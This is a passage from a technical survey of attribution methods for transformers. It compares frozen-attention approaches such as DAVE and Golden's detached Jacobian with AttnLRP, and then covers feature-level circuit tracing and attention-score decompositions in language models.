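Wróbel and colleagues call the first part the effective transformation and the second the operator variation. In an attention layer, the effective transformation is the value term, and the operator variation consists of the key and query terms. The operator variation comes from the change in the denominator in LayerNorm and from the change in the gate in GELU. For an input of 1, the GELU gate is 0.84, while the full derivative is 1.08.

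DAVE drops the second part in every layer. Each layer receives its input twice, once as the vector that L multiplies and once as a constant used to compute L. A single backward pass then gives the product of all the L matrices. Multiplying this product by the image would give nearly the same scores as a complete version of Ali and colleagues' rules, which also hold attention and the LayerNorm denominator constant.

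Wróbel and colleagues argue that the second part can be unstable even when L(x) is not. For example, if L(x) = 1 + 0.01 sin(1000x), then L stays within 1% of 1, but near x = 1 the second part swings between about −10 and 10. They show this with a toy function of their own and with heatmaps for a few images. Neither measures how much of the key and query terms in a trained model is noise of this kind.

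### Averaging over altered images

Heatmaps made from the first part alone still contain artefacts, such as a grid that follows the borders of the patches. To reduce them, DAVE repeats these steps 50 times:

1. Add random noise to the image. Then rotate it by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to a tenth of its width and height, and flip it left to right half of the time.
2. Run the model on the altered image and compute the gradient of the class score, holding L constant in every layer.
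3. Undo the flip, shift and rotation on the resulting map, so that each value returns to the part of the picture it came from.

It then averages the 50 maps and multiplies the average by the original image, pixel by pixel. Patterns that follow the object remain after averaging. The grid fades because its position differs from map to map, although the paper proves only that averaging can't make such artefacts larger.

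The noise can be strong. In the most heavily altered copies for ordinary vision transformers, each pixel is half its original value plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.87.

Averaging does not restore the key and query terms. In a single head without biases, a token's averaged score is ᾱ_t c_t, where ᾱ_t is its mean attention weight over the altered copies. Changes in attention between the copies affect this score, but none of it is attributed to whatever causes those changes. The scores also no longer add up to the prediction, because ᾱ_t generally differs from the attention weight for the original image.

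### What the decomposition adds and what the averaging adds

Wróbel and colleagues tested DAVE on ImageNet photos with four vision transformers, one of which, DINO, learned its image representations without labels. For their main test, they arranged photos of different classes in 500 two-by-two grids and measured what percentage of the positive scores fell on the photo of the class they were explaining. If the scores were spread evenly over the grid, this would be 25%.

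| Method | ViT-B | DeiT-B | DeiT-III-B | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 32.7 | 30.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 37.5 |
| Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method | 55.0 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 50.0 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 51.3 |

DAVE did best on all four models. In a second test, which measured the percentage of positive scores that fell inside a box around the object, it came first on three. On the fourth, ViT-B, it scored 78.6%, compared with 80.8% for Chefer and colleagues' method. DAVE also did well in a faithfulness test, reported as curves, in which the researchers deleted pixels from the lowest score upwards.

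These results don't show whether the gain comes from dropping the second part of the gradient or from the averaging. The ablations vary the number of samples, the rotation angle and the amount of noise, but there is no score for DAVE without averaging. Ali and colleagues' rules, which would have been a close substitute, aren't among the baselines. AttnLRP had no averaging, so its lower scores can't be attributed to its treatment of the softmax.

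SmoothGrad, which averages the full gradient over noisy copies of the image, provides some indirect evidence. It gained at most 1.6 points over gradient × input, so averaging over noise is not enough by itself, although SmoothGrad does not rotate or shift the image.

The results for B-cos networks come closer to separating the two effects. These networks have specially designed layers, and their built-in explanation also treats the network as an input-dependent linear map, without averaging. The percentages below are for an ordinary B-cos transformer and one that begins with convolutional layers:

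| Method | Grid test, ordinary | Grid test, convolutional | Box test, ordinary | Box test, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | 55.7 | 55.4 | 65.3 | 66.7 |
| Built-in explanation | 79.7 | 87.7 | 69.4 | 75.6 |
| DAVE | 84.0 | 88.4 | 78.6 | 79.6 |

In the grid test, switching from gradient × input to the built-in explanation added 24 and 32 points for the two versions, and switching from that to DAVE added another 4 and 1. In the box test, the second switch added more than the first for the ordinary version and less for the other. The decomposition therefore seems to account for most of the gain in the grid test, at least in networks designed to be explained in this way.

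*Playing the Network Backward* (2026) measured the effect of averaging on its own in ViT-B/16, using a different rule that also holds attention fixed. Averaging over 50 altered images raised the share of the scores inside the object's outline from 0.509 to 0.520, and the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object in 76% of images instead of 72%. But a faithfulness score based on changing the top 20% of pixels worsened from 6.97 to 7.72 (lower is better), and the time per image rose from 0.10 to 4.93 seconds. Averaging may therefore make heatmaps tidier but less faithful.

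### How AttnLRP passes relevance through the softmax

Achtibat et al. say that the method of Ali et al. produces considerably better explanations, but object that stopping at the softmax leaves open how to apply LRP to non-linear operations. You et al. report this objection more bluntly, as a criticism that the frozen-attention rule is unfaithful because it ignores the attention weights.

AttnLRP needs two additional rules. The first covers products. The head's output is a sum of products α_t v_t, and each product receives relevance in proportion to its share of the sum. It then passes half to the attention weight and half to the value. The second rule takes relevance from the attention weights back to the scores:

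R(s_t) = s_t (R(α_t) − α_t Σ_u R(α_u)).

The relevance then divides equally between query and key, because the score is itself built from products.

The softmax rule doesn't conserve relevance, and Achtibat and colleagues defend this. They argue that the softmax has a hidden bias, because it gives each of N tokens a weight of 1/N even when all scores are zero, and that this bias should absorb part of the relevance.

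To see how this differs from freezing attention, we can apply the rules to a single head without biases. This calculation is our own. The value receives ½ α_t c_t and so does the attention weight. The softmax rule turns the attention weight's relevance into ½ α_t s_t (c_t − f), and half of that goes to the key. A token that doesn't supply the query therefore scores

½ α_t c_t + ¼ α_t s_t (c_t − f).

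This is half the average of α_t c_t, which is gradient × input with frozen attention, and α_t c_t + α_t s_t (c_t − f), which is ordinary gradient × input. The overall factor of one half doesn't affect the ranking. So in a single head, the dispute is about how much to weight the key term relative to the value term. The relative weight is 0 with frozen attention, 1/2 in AttnLRP and 1 in ordinary gradient × input.

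Like gradient × input, AttnLRP also depends on the arbitrary zero point of the attention scores.

For vision transformers, Achtibat and colleagues add a rule for linear layers that gives extra weight to positive contributions. They found that gradients were visibly noisy in vision transformers but not in language models, which might help explain why DAVE puts so much emphasis on removing noise.

### Conservation as a reason to freeze attention

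*HiLRP* applies LRP to vision transformers that merge patches between layers or restrict attention to small windows. It holds attention fixed because this conserves more relevance. In its ablation, AttnLRP's softmax rule retained 29% of the relevance, compared with 82% when holding attention fixed.

We can see why in the single head. With frozen attention, the scores add up to f. With AttnLRP, they add up to ½ (f + Cov(s, c)), including the query's share. When attention is saturated, the covariance is close to zero, so one layer drops about half of the prediction, and this happens many times in a deep model.

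But Achtibat and colleagues expect the softmax to absorb relevance, so this loss isn't necessarily an error. HiLRP also falls well short of conservation at the pixels. On five models, its pixel scores added up to between 13% and 77% of the output, with two models below 20%. *HiLRP* attributes the shortfall to its rules for the patch embedding and the convolutional layers.

Checking conservation does reveal one failure that localisation tests miss. When the researchers applied AttnLRP to the same five models without adding rules for the new layers, the scores summed to zero on four of them because normalisation layers cancelled the relevance. The highest-scoring pixel still fell inside the object in 80% to 93% of images. This supports handling normalisation properly, but has little bearing on whether to freeze attention.

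*Playing the Network Backward*, which also mentions conservation, describes the backward pass as a game in which two players move a piece from the model's output back towards the pixels. Negative weights pass the turn to the opponent, and a pixel's score is the difference between the weighted traffic that reaches it on each player's turn. Depending on the rules of the game, optimal play reproduces ordinary gradients or a family of LRP rules that treat positive and negative contributions separately. In an attention layer, the weights from the forward pass guide the choice of route, and the piece can move only through the values. The resulting scores explain the network with its attention weights fixed at their forward-pass values.

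### Measured comparisons of the two rules

*Playing the Network Backward* reports that the share of the scores inside the object fell from 0.711 to 0.624 when it sent an ordinary gradient through the attention blocks of ViT-B/16. The drop may not come only from the key and query terms, because the change also replaced the LRP rule for the values, and the researchers had tuned the other settings with attention fixed.

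Its comparison with AttnLRP is more useful, because each method's settings came from a search on the same validation images:

| Method | Share of scores inside the object (higher is better) | Top 20% of pixels changed (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| AttnLRP | 0.644 | 6.43 |
| Game method, standard settings | 0.509 | 6.97 |
| Game method, tuned for localisation | 0.711 | 7.48 |

The game method holds attention fixed in both versions, so freezing attention can't explain why the tuned version beat AttnLRP. The lead depended on other settings, especially a low "temperature" that concentrates the scores on the strongest routes. AttnLRP was the most faithful of the three on the pixel test, and it stayed ahead (6.43 against 6.78) when the researchers chose the game method's settings for faithfulness.

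*HiLRP* reports that the softmax rule localises better than its own rule on ViT-B. In its benchmark of 100 images per model, the highest-scoring pixel fell inside the object in 78% of images with AttnLRP and 70% with HiLRP. On DeiT-B, HiLRP did better, with 90% against 84% for AttnLRP. With so few images, these differences are too small to show which rule is better.

For text, frozen attention did better in You and colleagues' leave-one-out tests on short reviews, but their removal tests on the same reviews gave mixed results. When they removed the most important tokens first, AttnLRP's ranking reduced the model's output further, to an average of 0.05 compared with 0.22 for frozen attention. When they removed the least important first, frozen attention's ranking preserved the output better, at 1.00 compared with 0.88.

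They then switched from AttnLRP's rule to frozen attention in only some of BERT's 12 layers. Switching the middle and later layers gave the largest gains, whereas AttnLRP's rule could be more useful in the early ones. Choosing one rule for the whole model may therefore be a mistake.

You et al. suggest two reasons for errors at the softmax. The first is that when all scores are equal, LRP spreads relevance evenly over the inputs, even if they are all close to zero. This doesn't seem to apply to AttnLRP's softmax rule, which multiplies by the score s_t and so gives a score of zero no relevance. The second is that a linear estimate fails for large changes. The estimate can be too large as well as too small. For example, if two tokens both have a score of 10, lowering one score to zero reduces that token's attention weight by about 0.5, but the derivative predicts a reduction of 2.5.

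### Explanations that depend on how a function is written

You and colleagues also object that AttnLRP violates implementation invariance, the principle that networks computing the same function should get the same explanation. One example is their product of three numbers, in which the grouping changed which number was most relevant. They also tested the objection on a small attention model without a softmax, trained to recognise handwritten digits. Without a softmax, the output is the same whether the queries are multiplied by the keys first or the keys by the values first.

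AttnLRP's explanations of the two versions correlated at only 0.79 with each other, and at 0.07 and −0.07 with the effects of leaving out single pixels. Integrated Gradients gave identical explanations for both versions, but its correlation with these effects was −0.37. An explanation can therefore be invariant and still fail to predict the effect of removing a pixel.

The softmax in an ordinary transformer prevents this regrouping, so the experiment doesn't show how much the problem matters in practice. You et al. suggest treating a larger part of the attention block as a single unit, which would leave fewer arbitrary steps, but they haven't tested this.

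The objection also applies to frozen attention, because there is usually more than one way to write a function as L(x) x. For example, suppose the function multiplies two inputs, 3 and 4, to get 12. Treating the 3 as the constant gives all 12 points of credit to the second input, treating the 4 as the constant gives them to the first, and AttnLRP's rule would give each input 6. The ordinary gradient is (4, 3) however we write the function. In attention, it seems natural to treat the weights as the constant because the head averages the values, but we then assume from the start that the credit belongs to the values.

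### A token that only redirects attention

Suppose a head attends to two image patches, A and B, with c_A = 1 and c_B = −1. A third token, the cue, supplies the query but receives no attention. In a photo, the cue might be a patch of sky that leads the head to attend to wings. The query is a single number, q, and the keys of A and B are 1 and −1, so their scores are q and −q.

If q is 2, patch A gets 98% of the attention and f is 0.96. Without the cue, q is 0, the patches get equal attention and f is 0. With q = −2, f would be −0.96. The cue thus determines the prediction, but it has no value term:

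| | q = 0.5 | q = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction f | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Fall in f when the cue is removed | 0.46 | 0.96 |
| Cue's score with frozen attention | 0 | 0 |
| Cue's score with AttnLRP | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| Cue's score with gradient × input | 0.39 | 0.14 |

With attention frozen, the scores for A and B add up to f, so the conservation test doesn't detect the problem. DAVE's averaging wouldn't help either, because the cue's score is zero in every altered copy.

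AttnLRP gives the cue some credit, but when q is 2 the cue gets only 0.07, even after we double the scores to undo the overall factor of one half. A stronger cue saturates the attention more, which makes the derivative smaller. Keeping the gradient through the softmax therefore works poorly when the cue matters most. Recomputing the attention weights without the cue, as Kramár and colleagues do for patched queries and keys, gives the correct fall of 0.96.

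Localisation tests can't show whether a method should credit such cues. If the patch of sky lies outside the object, any positive score it receives lowers the method's result, even if the model relied on it. *Playing the Network Backward* acknowledges a related problem, that concentrating the scores can remove evidence outside the object that the network used. Tests that delete pixels are fairer in this respect, because deleting an important cue changes the output.

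Much of the disagreement comes from conflating what the attended values contributed with why the head attended to them. For this head, frozen attention correctly gives the contributions as 0.98 from A and −0.02 from B, and including the key and query terms would only obscure them. The head attended to A because of the cue, and the values played no part in that.

It seems better to answer the second question with a separate calculation than to mix both into one score per token. One option is to change the cue and recompute the attention weights. Another is to explain the difference between the two attention scores, s_A − s_B, instead of the class score. Here that difference is 2q, which is zero without the cue. *HiLRP* notes that relevance can start from any differentiable number the model computes, and uses this to explain how well an image matches a caption. In a deep model, the second option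 would need a separate run for each attention score, so one would first have to decide which heads are worth explaining.

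## Large language models with their attention held fixed

When attention weights are held fixed, a head's output is a linear function of the embeddings. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) used this fact to analyze small language models in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Researchers have since extended the idea to models with billions of parameters, where it shows exactly what each input token added to the output. Explaining why each head attended where it did takes a separate calculation.

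### Running a model twice

Elhage and colleagues studied models with at most two layers, with attention but no feed-forward blocks, and ignored biases and normalisation. They suggest imagining two runs of such a model on the same text. The first records every attention weight, and the second uses the recorded weights instead of computing new ones. Both runs give the same output, but in the second it is a linear function of the tokens.

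For one layer, the logits at position i (the model's scores for every possible next token) are

W_U e_i + Σ_h Σ_t α_it^h W_U W_o^h W_v^h e_t.

Here h runs over the heads, W_o^h turns a head's averaged values into its output, and W_U turns a vector into logits. In Elhage and colleagues' terms, a head's OV circuit determines what it copies and how this affects the logits, while its QK circuit, made up of the query and key matrices, sets the attention weights.

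This separation explains some odd mistakes in one-layer models. For a given attention weight, a head's contribution to the logits depends only on the token it attends to. If a head that attends to "keep" makes both "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay" more likely, it must also make "keep … in bay" more likely.

In a two-layer model, the first layer's heads also affect the second layer's queries and keys. Elhage and colleagues consider this probably the most radical difference from a one-layer model, but the linear formula with fixed attention weights leaves it out.

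### Making a whole language model linear

Modern language models also contain normalisation layers and feed-forward blocks, which aren't linear. In *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (2025), Golden makes them linear for one input at a time by treating three quantities as constants when computing the gradient:

- The attention weights, so that only the values vary.
- The number that RMSNorm divides by.
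- The gates in the feed-forward blocks. The Swish function, for example, multiplies a number x by a gate, sigmoid(x), which lies between 0 and 1. Llama 3 uses SwiGLU, which multiplies the output of Swish by another linear function of the input, and there Golden holds the whole Swish output constant.

*DAVE* later applied the same idea to vision transformers.

Each operation now multiplies its input by a fixed matrix. Two operations in a row multiply it by the product of their matrices, and a skip connection adds the identity matrix. The whole model therefore reduces to one fixed matrix per input token:

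y = Σ_t J_t⁺ e_t,

where y is the vector from which the model computes its logits. Golden calls these matrices the detached Jacobian. The derivative of a fixed linear map is the map's own matrix, so standard software can compute J_t⁺, and multiplying by the embeddings gives back y. This works only if the linear layers have no biases, as in many open models, because a bias adds to the output without multiplying any embedding.

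Multiplying the ordinary Jacobian by the input doesn't generally reproduce the output. At x = 1, Swish's gate and output are both 0.73, but its ordinary derivative is 0.93, so multiplying the derivative by the input overstates the output by 27%. For RMSNorm, the same calculation gives almost zero, as it did for LayerNorm.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), the earlier version of Golden's paper, tests both Jacobians on the text "The bridge out of Marin is the", using two sizes each of Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3. The detached Jacobian reproduces the output vector with a relative error of about 10⁻⁶ in 32-bit arithmetic and 10⁻³ in 16-bit arithmetic, while the ordinary Jacobian does not reproduce it. In the later version, which uses 64-bit arithmetic, the error is below 10⁻¹³. Since the error shrinks as the precision increases, it is presumably due to rounding.

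### Reading the matrices

In Llama 3.2 3B, each token's matrix has 3,072 rows and columns, or about 9.4 million entries. Golden summarises it with the singular value decomposition, which splits the matrix into parts. Each part takes the embedding's component along one input direction and produces a proportional amount of one output direction. For the sentence about Marin, the strongest input directions were close to the embeddings of words such as "bridge" and "Marin". The output directions corresponded to possible next words, including "most", which the model predicted.

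A few singular components account for nearly all of each matrix. Golden measures this with the stable rank, the sum of the squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value, which equals 1 when only one singular value is nonzero. Over 100 short phrases, the first token's matrix had an average stable rank of 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B.

The meaning of the words is harder to judge. In Qwen 3 14B, the lists for the bridge sentence contain "highway" and "coastline", but also "Saddam" and "Elvis". Without a comparison, such as lists from shuffled matrices, a reader can't tell how many of the sensible words would have appeared by chance.

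Golden also used the matrices to steer models. He computed the detached Jacobian at a middle layer for "The Golden Gate", applied it to the embeddings of a new phrase and mixed the result into the model's own vector at that layer. Qwen 3 8B then continued "Here is a painting of the" with "Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco". Golden takes this as evidence that the matrices capture meaning, although he reports only three pilot examples. If the middle-layer matrix has a stable rank near 1, it maps almost every embedding to the same direction or its opposite, so the method may do little more than add a fixed "Golden Gate" vector.

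### An exact result for one input

In the earlier example, y = x · x, y is 9 when x is 3. Multiplying x by the derivative with one factor held constant gives 9, while multiplying it by the ordinary derivative gives 18. But the ordinary derivative is better for estimating how y changes. If x rises to 3.1, y rises to 9.61. The ordinary derivative gives an estimate of 9.6, and the constant-factor derivative gives 9.3.

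Similarly, the detached Jacobian reconstructs a language model's output but doesn't correctly predict how the output responds to even a very small change in the input. The phrase "locally linear" in the earlier version's title could suggest otherwise. Golden says in both versions that the matrices are accurate only at the input for which he computed them, and that they would be extremely different a short distance away. He adds that this matters less for language models because their inputs are always the embeddings of actual tokens. But finding the effect of a different word still requires running the model again.

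A tiny reconstruction error is also weak evidence for an explanation, because it is easy to achieve. For a text with a single token, multiplying the matrix y eᵀ/|e|² by e gives exactly y, whatever the model does internally. The detached Jacobian is more informative than this matrix because it is built from the model's own weights.

Even so, the choice of constants isn't unique, as in the earlier example of multiplying 3 by 4. In SwiGLU, one could instead hold constant both the gate inside Swish and the factor that multiplies Swish. The reconstruction would still be exact, but the tokens could receive different contributions.

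### Exact contributions and attention maps

If u is the output vector for a possible next word, u·J_t⁺ e_t is what token t adds to that word's logit. These contributions sum to the logit exactly. Since the attention weights are constants in the calculation, one might expect the contributions to resemble at least one of the model's attention maps, but they don't have to. Take a layer with two heads whose outputs add up, again with invented numbers:

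| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention in head 1 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Attention in head 2 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| c_t in head 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| c_t in head 2 | −1 | 1 | 2 |
| Exact contribution | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

In both heads, A gets the most attention, then B, then C, and the order is the same in any average of the two. The order of their contributions is the reverse. A's contribution through head 2 cancels most of its contribution through head 1, while C gets little attention but has large values.

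In a full language model, a token's contribution can differ from its attention for other reasons too. The last token's embedding reaches the output through skip connections, so it can contribute without receiving any attention. A feed-forward gate can nearly eliminate what a head copied from a token without changing the attention maps in that layer or any earlier one.

An attention weight also applies to the whole of a token's value vector. Suppose the vector for "cities" represents both that the word is plural and that it refers to a place. A head that attends to it gives both facts the same weight, although the model may need only the plural to choose the next verb. To separate their effects, we need to compute a contribution for each part of the vector.

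### Attribution graphs

In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic compute such contributions between features, which are directions in a model's internal vectors that often correspond to a recognisable concept. To find the features, they train an additional network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to reproduce the outputs of the feed-forward blocks with only a few features active at a time.

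This reproduction is imperfect. When Ameisen and colleagues substituted their largest transcoder for the feed-forward blocks of an 18-layer model, the most likely next token stayed the same for 50% of test prompts. To analyse a particular prompt, they add a correction for each remaining error and fix the attention weights and normalisation denominators at their original values, so that the output matches the original exactly. They caution that the modified model may still produce this output by a different mechanism, and they check their graphs by changing features and observing the effects.

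In an attribution graph, each arrow from one feature to another has the weight

(activation of the source) × (derivative of the target's input with respect to that activation).

The derivative treats the attention weights, the normalization denominators and the outputs of the original feed-forward blocks as constants. The values of the arrows into a feature add up to its total input before the activation threshold is applied. *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs* (2024) had already pointed out that OV circuits and transcoders form a strictly linear system for a given input, so one forward and one backward pass are enough to find a circuit.

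For the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model completes the acronym with "DAG". The graph contains paths from "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" to features that promote their first letters, and from there to the output. "National" has very little influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect it matters mainly by changing where the heads attend, which the graph can't show. They write that the graphs account for the information that moves between tokens, "but not why the model moved that information".

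Holding attention fixed can make a graph almost useless. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph has a strong arrow from the earlier "Sally" to the output, so we can see that the model copied the name but not how it found the right word to copy.

### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this by explaining the attention scores themselves. They train sparse autoencoders, another kind of network that splits vectors into features, on the model's internal vector at every layer. The vector at the query position is then a sum of feature directions x_i with activations a_i, and the vector at the key position a sum of directions z_j with activations b_j. Since the score is a dot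 product of a query and a key, it splits into one product for each pair:

s = Σ_i Σ_j a_i b_j (W_q x_i)·(W_k z_j)/√d.

The full expression also includes terms for biases and for the autoencoder's reconstruction error, and all the terms add up exactly to the score.

One of their prompts mentions "Aunt Mary Sue" and later breaks off after "Aunt Mary", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sue". Suppose that two features are active on each side, with the activations in parentheses. The last factor in each cell is the strength of the interaction. All the numbers are invented:

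| | Key: follows "Mary" (1.5) | Key: name of an aunt or uncle (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Query: "Mary" (2) | 2 × 1.5 × 1.0 = 3.0 | 2 × 2 × 0.1 = 0.4 |
| Query: name of an aunt or uncle (1) | 1 × 1.5 × (−0.2) = −0.3 | 1 × 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 |

The score for "Sue" is 3.0 + 0.4 − 0.3 + 1.6 = 4.7. In the actual model, Kamath and colleagues also found that the two matching pairs contributed independently and that the mixed pairs contributed little.

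A large product may not explain why one token gets more attention than another. The earlier "Mary" is also part of an aunt's name, but it doesn't follow "Mary". If its other key feature has the same activation as for "Sue", its score is 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.0. The product of 1.6 adds equally to both scores, so it can't explain why "Sue" gets more attention. The difference of 2.7 comes entirely from the feature for following "Mary". If these were the only two tokens, "Sue" would get 94% of the attention.

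Kamath and colleagues acknowledge that their method explains attention scores but not attention weights, which also depend on the scores of all other tokens. They can inspect those scores too, including negative products, but have no automatic way to find the ones that matter. Many models also use rotary position embeddings, which make the interaction between a query and a key depend on their positions, so the features alone don't determine the score.

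To decide which heads to examine, Kamath and colleagues divide each arrow's attention component among the heads that carry it. A head's share is its attention weight multiplied by how strongly its value and output matrices turn the source feature into the target feature. They let each arrow cross only one layer, which avoids the enormous number of paths through several layers of heads. But the effects passing through feed-forward blocks are then no longer exactly linear, so the graphs may be harder to interpret or may apply only to the specific prompt.

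### Checking the explanations by changing features

Kamath and colleagues tested several explanations by strengthening or weakening features in Claude 3.5 Haiku:

- In the "Aunt Sally" prompt, they weakened the feature for an aunt's or uncle's name on the key side of the relevant heads. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts.
- Haiku completes a French prompt asking for the opposite of "petit" (small) with "grand" (large). When they suppressed "opposite" features on the query side, the model began to predict "petit" and words of similar meaning, such as "faible".
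- Asked whether a banana is yellow, Haiku answers "Yes". One group of heads responds to colours that fit the banana and another to colours that don't. Replacing "yellow" with "red" features in the queries of these heads moved their attention as expected and changed the answer to "No".

These tests are stronger evidence than an exact reconstruction, because an explanation could reconstruct the score perfectly and still wrongly predict the effect of a change. However, they cover only a few prompts in one model, and the autoencoders miss part of the computation. For a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, Kamath and colleagues found a feature for correct answers that directed attention to option B. They could only partly trace that feature's origin, because reconstruction errors obscured the inputs from other tokens.

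Kamath and colleagues also found another problem with reading one attention map at a time. In the "Aunt Sally" case, they had to change about 3% to 10% of all heads to get the effect, but fewer than half as many when they froze the attention of the other heads. They suspect that later heads normally compensate by attending to "Sally" when the original heads stop.

### Later work on why heads attend

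*Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) studies a similar prompt about opposites in a model with sparse attention. Five key–query pairs in late layers carried 80% of the attribution from features for "large" to the output "small". According to the paper, this agrees with the results from Haiku. The match may be partial, since "opposite" features affected mainly the keys in the sparse model, whereas the Haiku experiment changed them on the query side.

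*Layer-wise Target Propagation* includes the cause of attention in the same backward pass as everything else by differentiating through the softmax and passing separate signals to the queries and keys. These signals are similar to the query and key terms derived earlier. This method avoids training autoencoders, but the softmax derivative is still close to zero when attention is saturated. Splitting the score doesn't have this problem because the score comes before the softmax.

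Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, look directly for the parts of queries and keys that interact. They use contrasts between covariances to split the joint space of queries and keys into low-dimensional components. Attention scores are high when query and key features align within such a component. They tested the method in a simplified setting, then applied it to large language models and found components for categories of meaning and for binding, which links items that belong together in a text.
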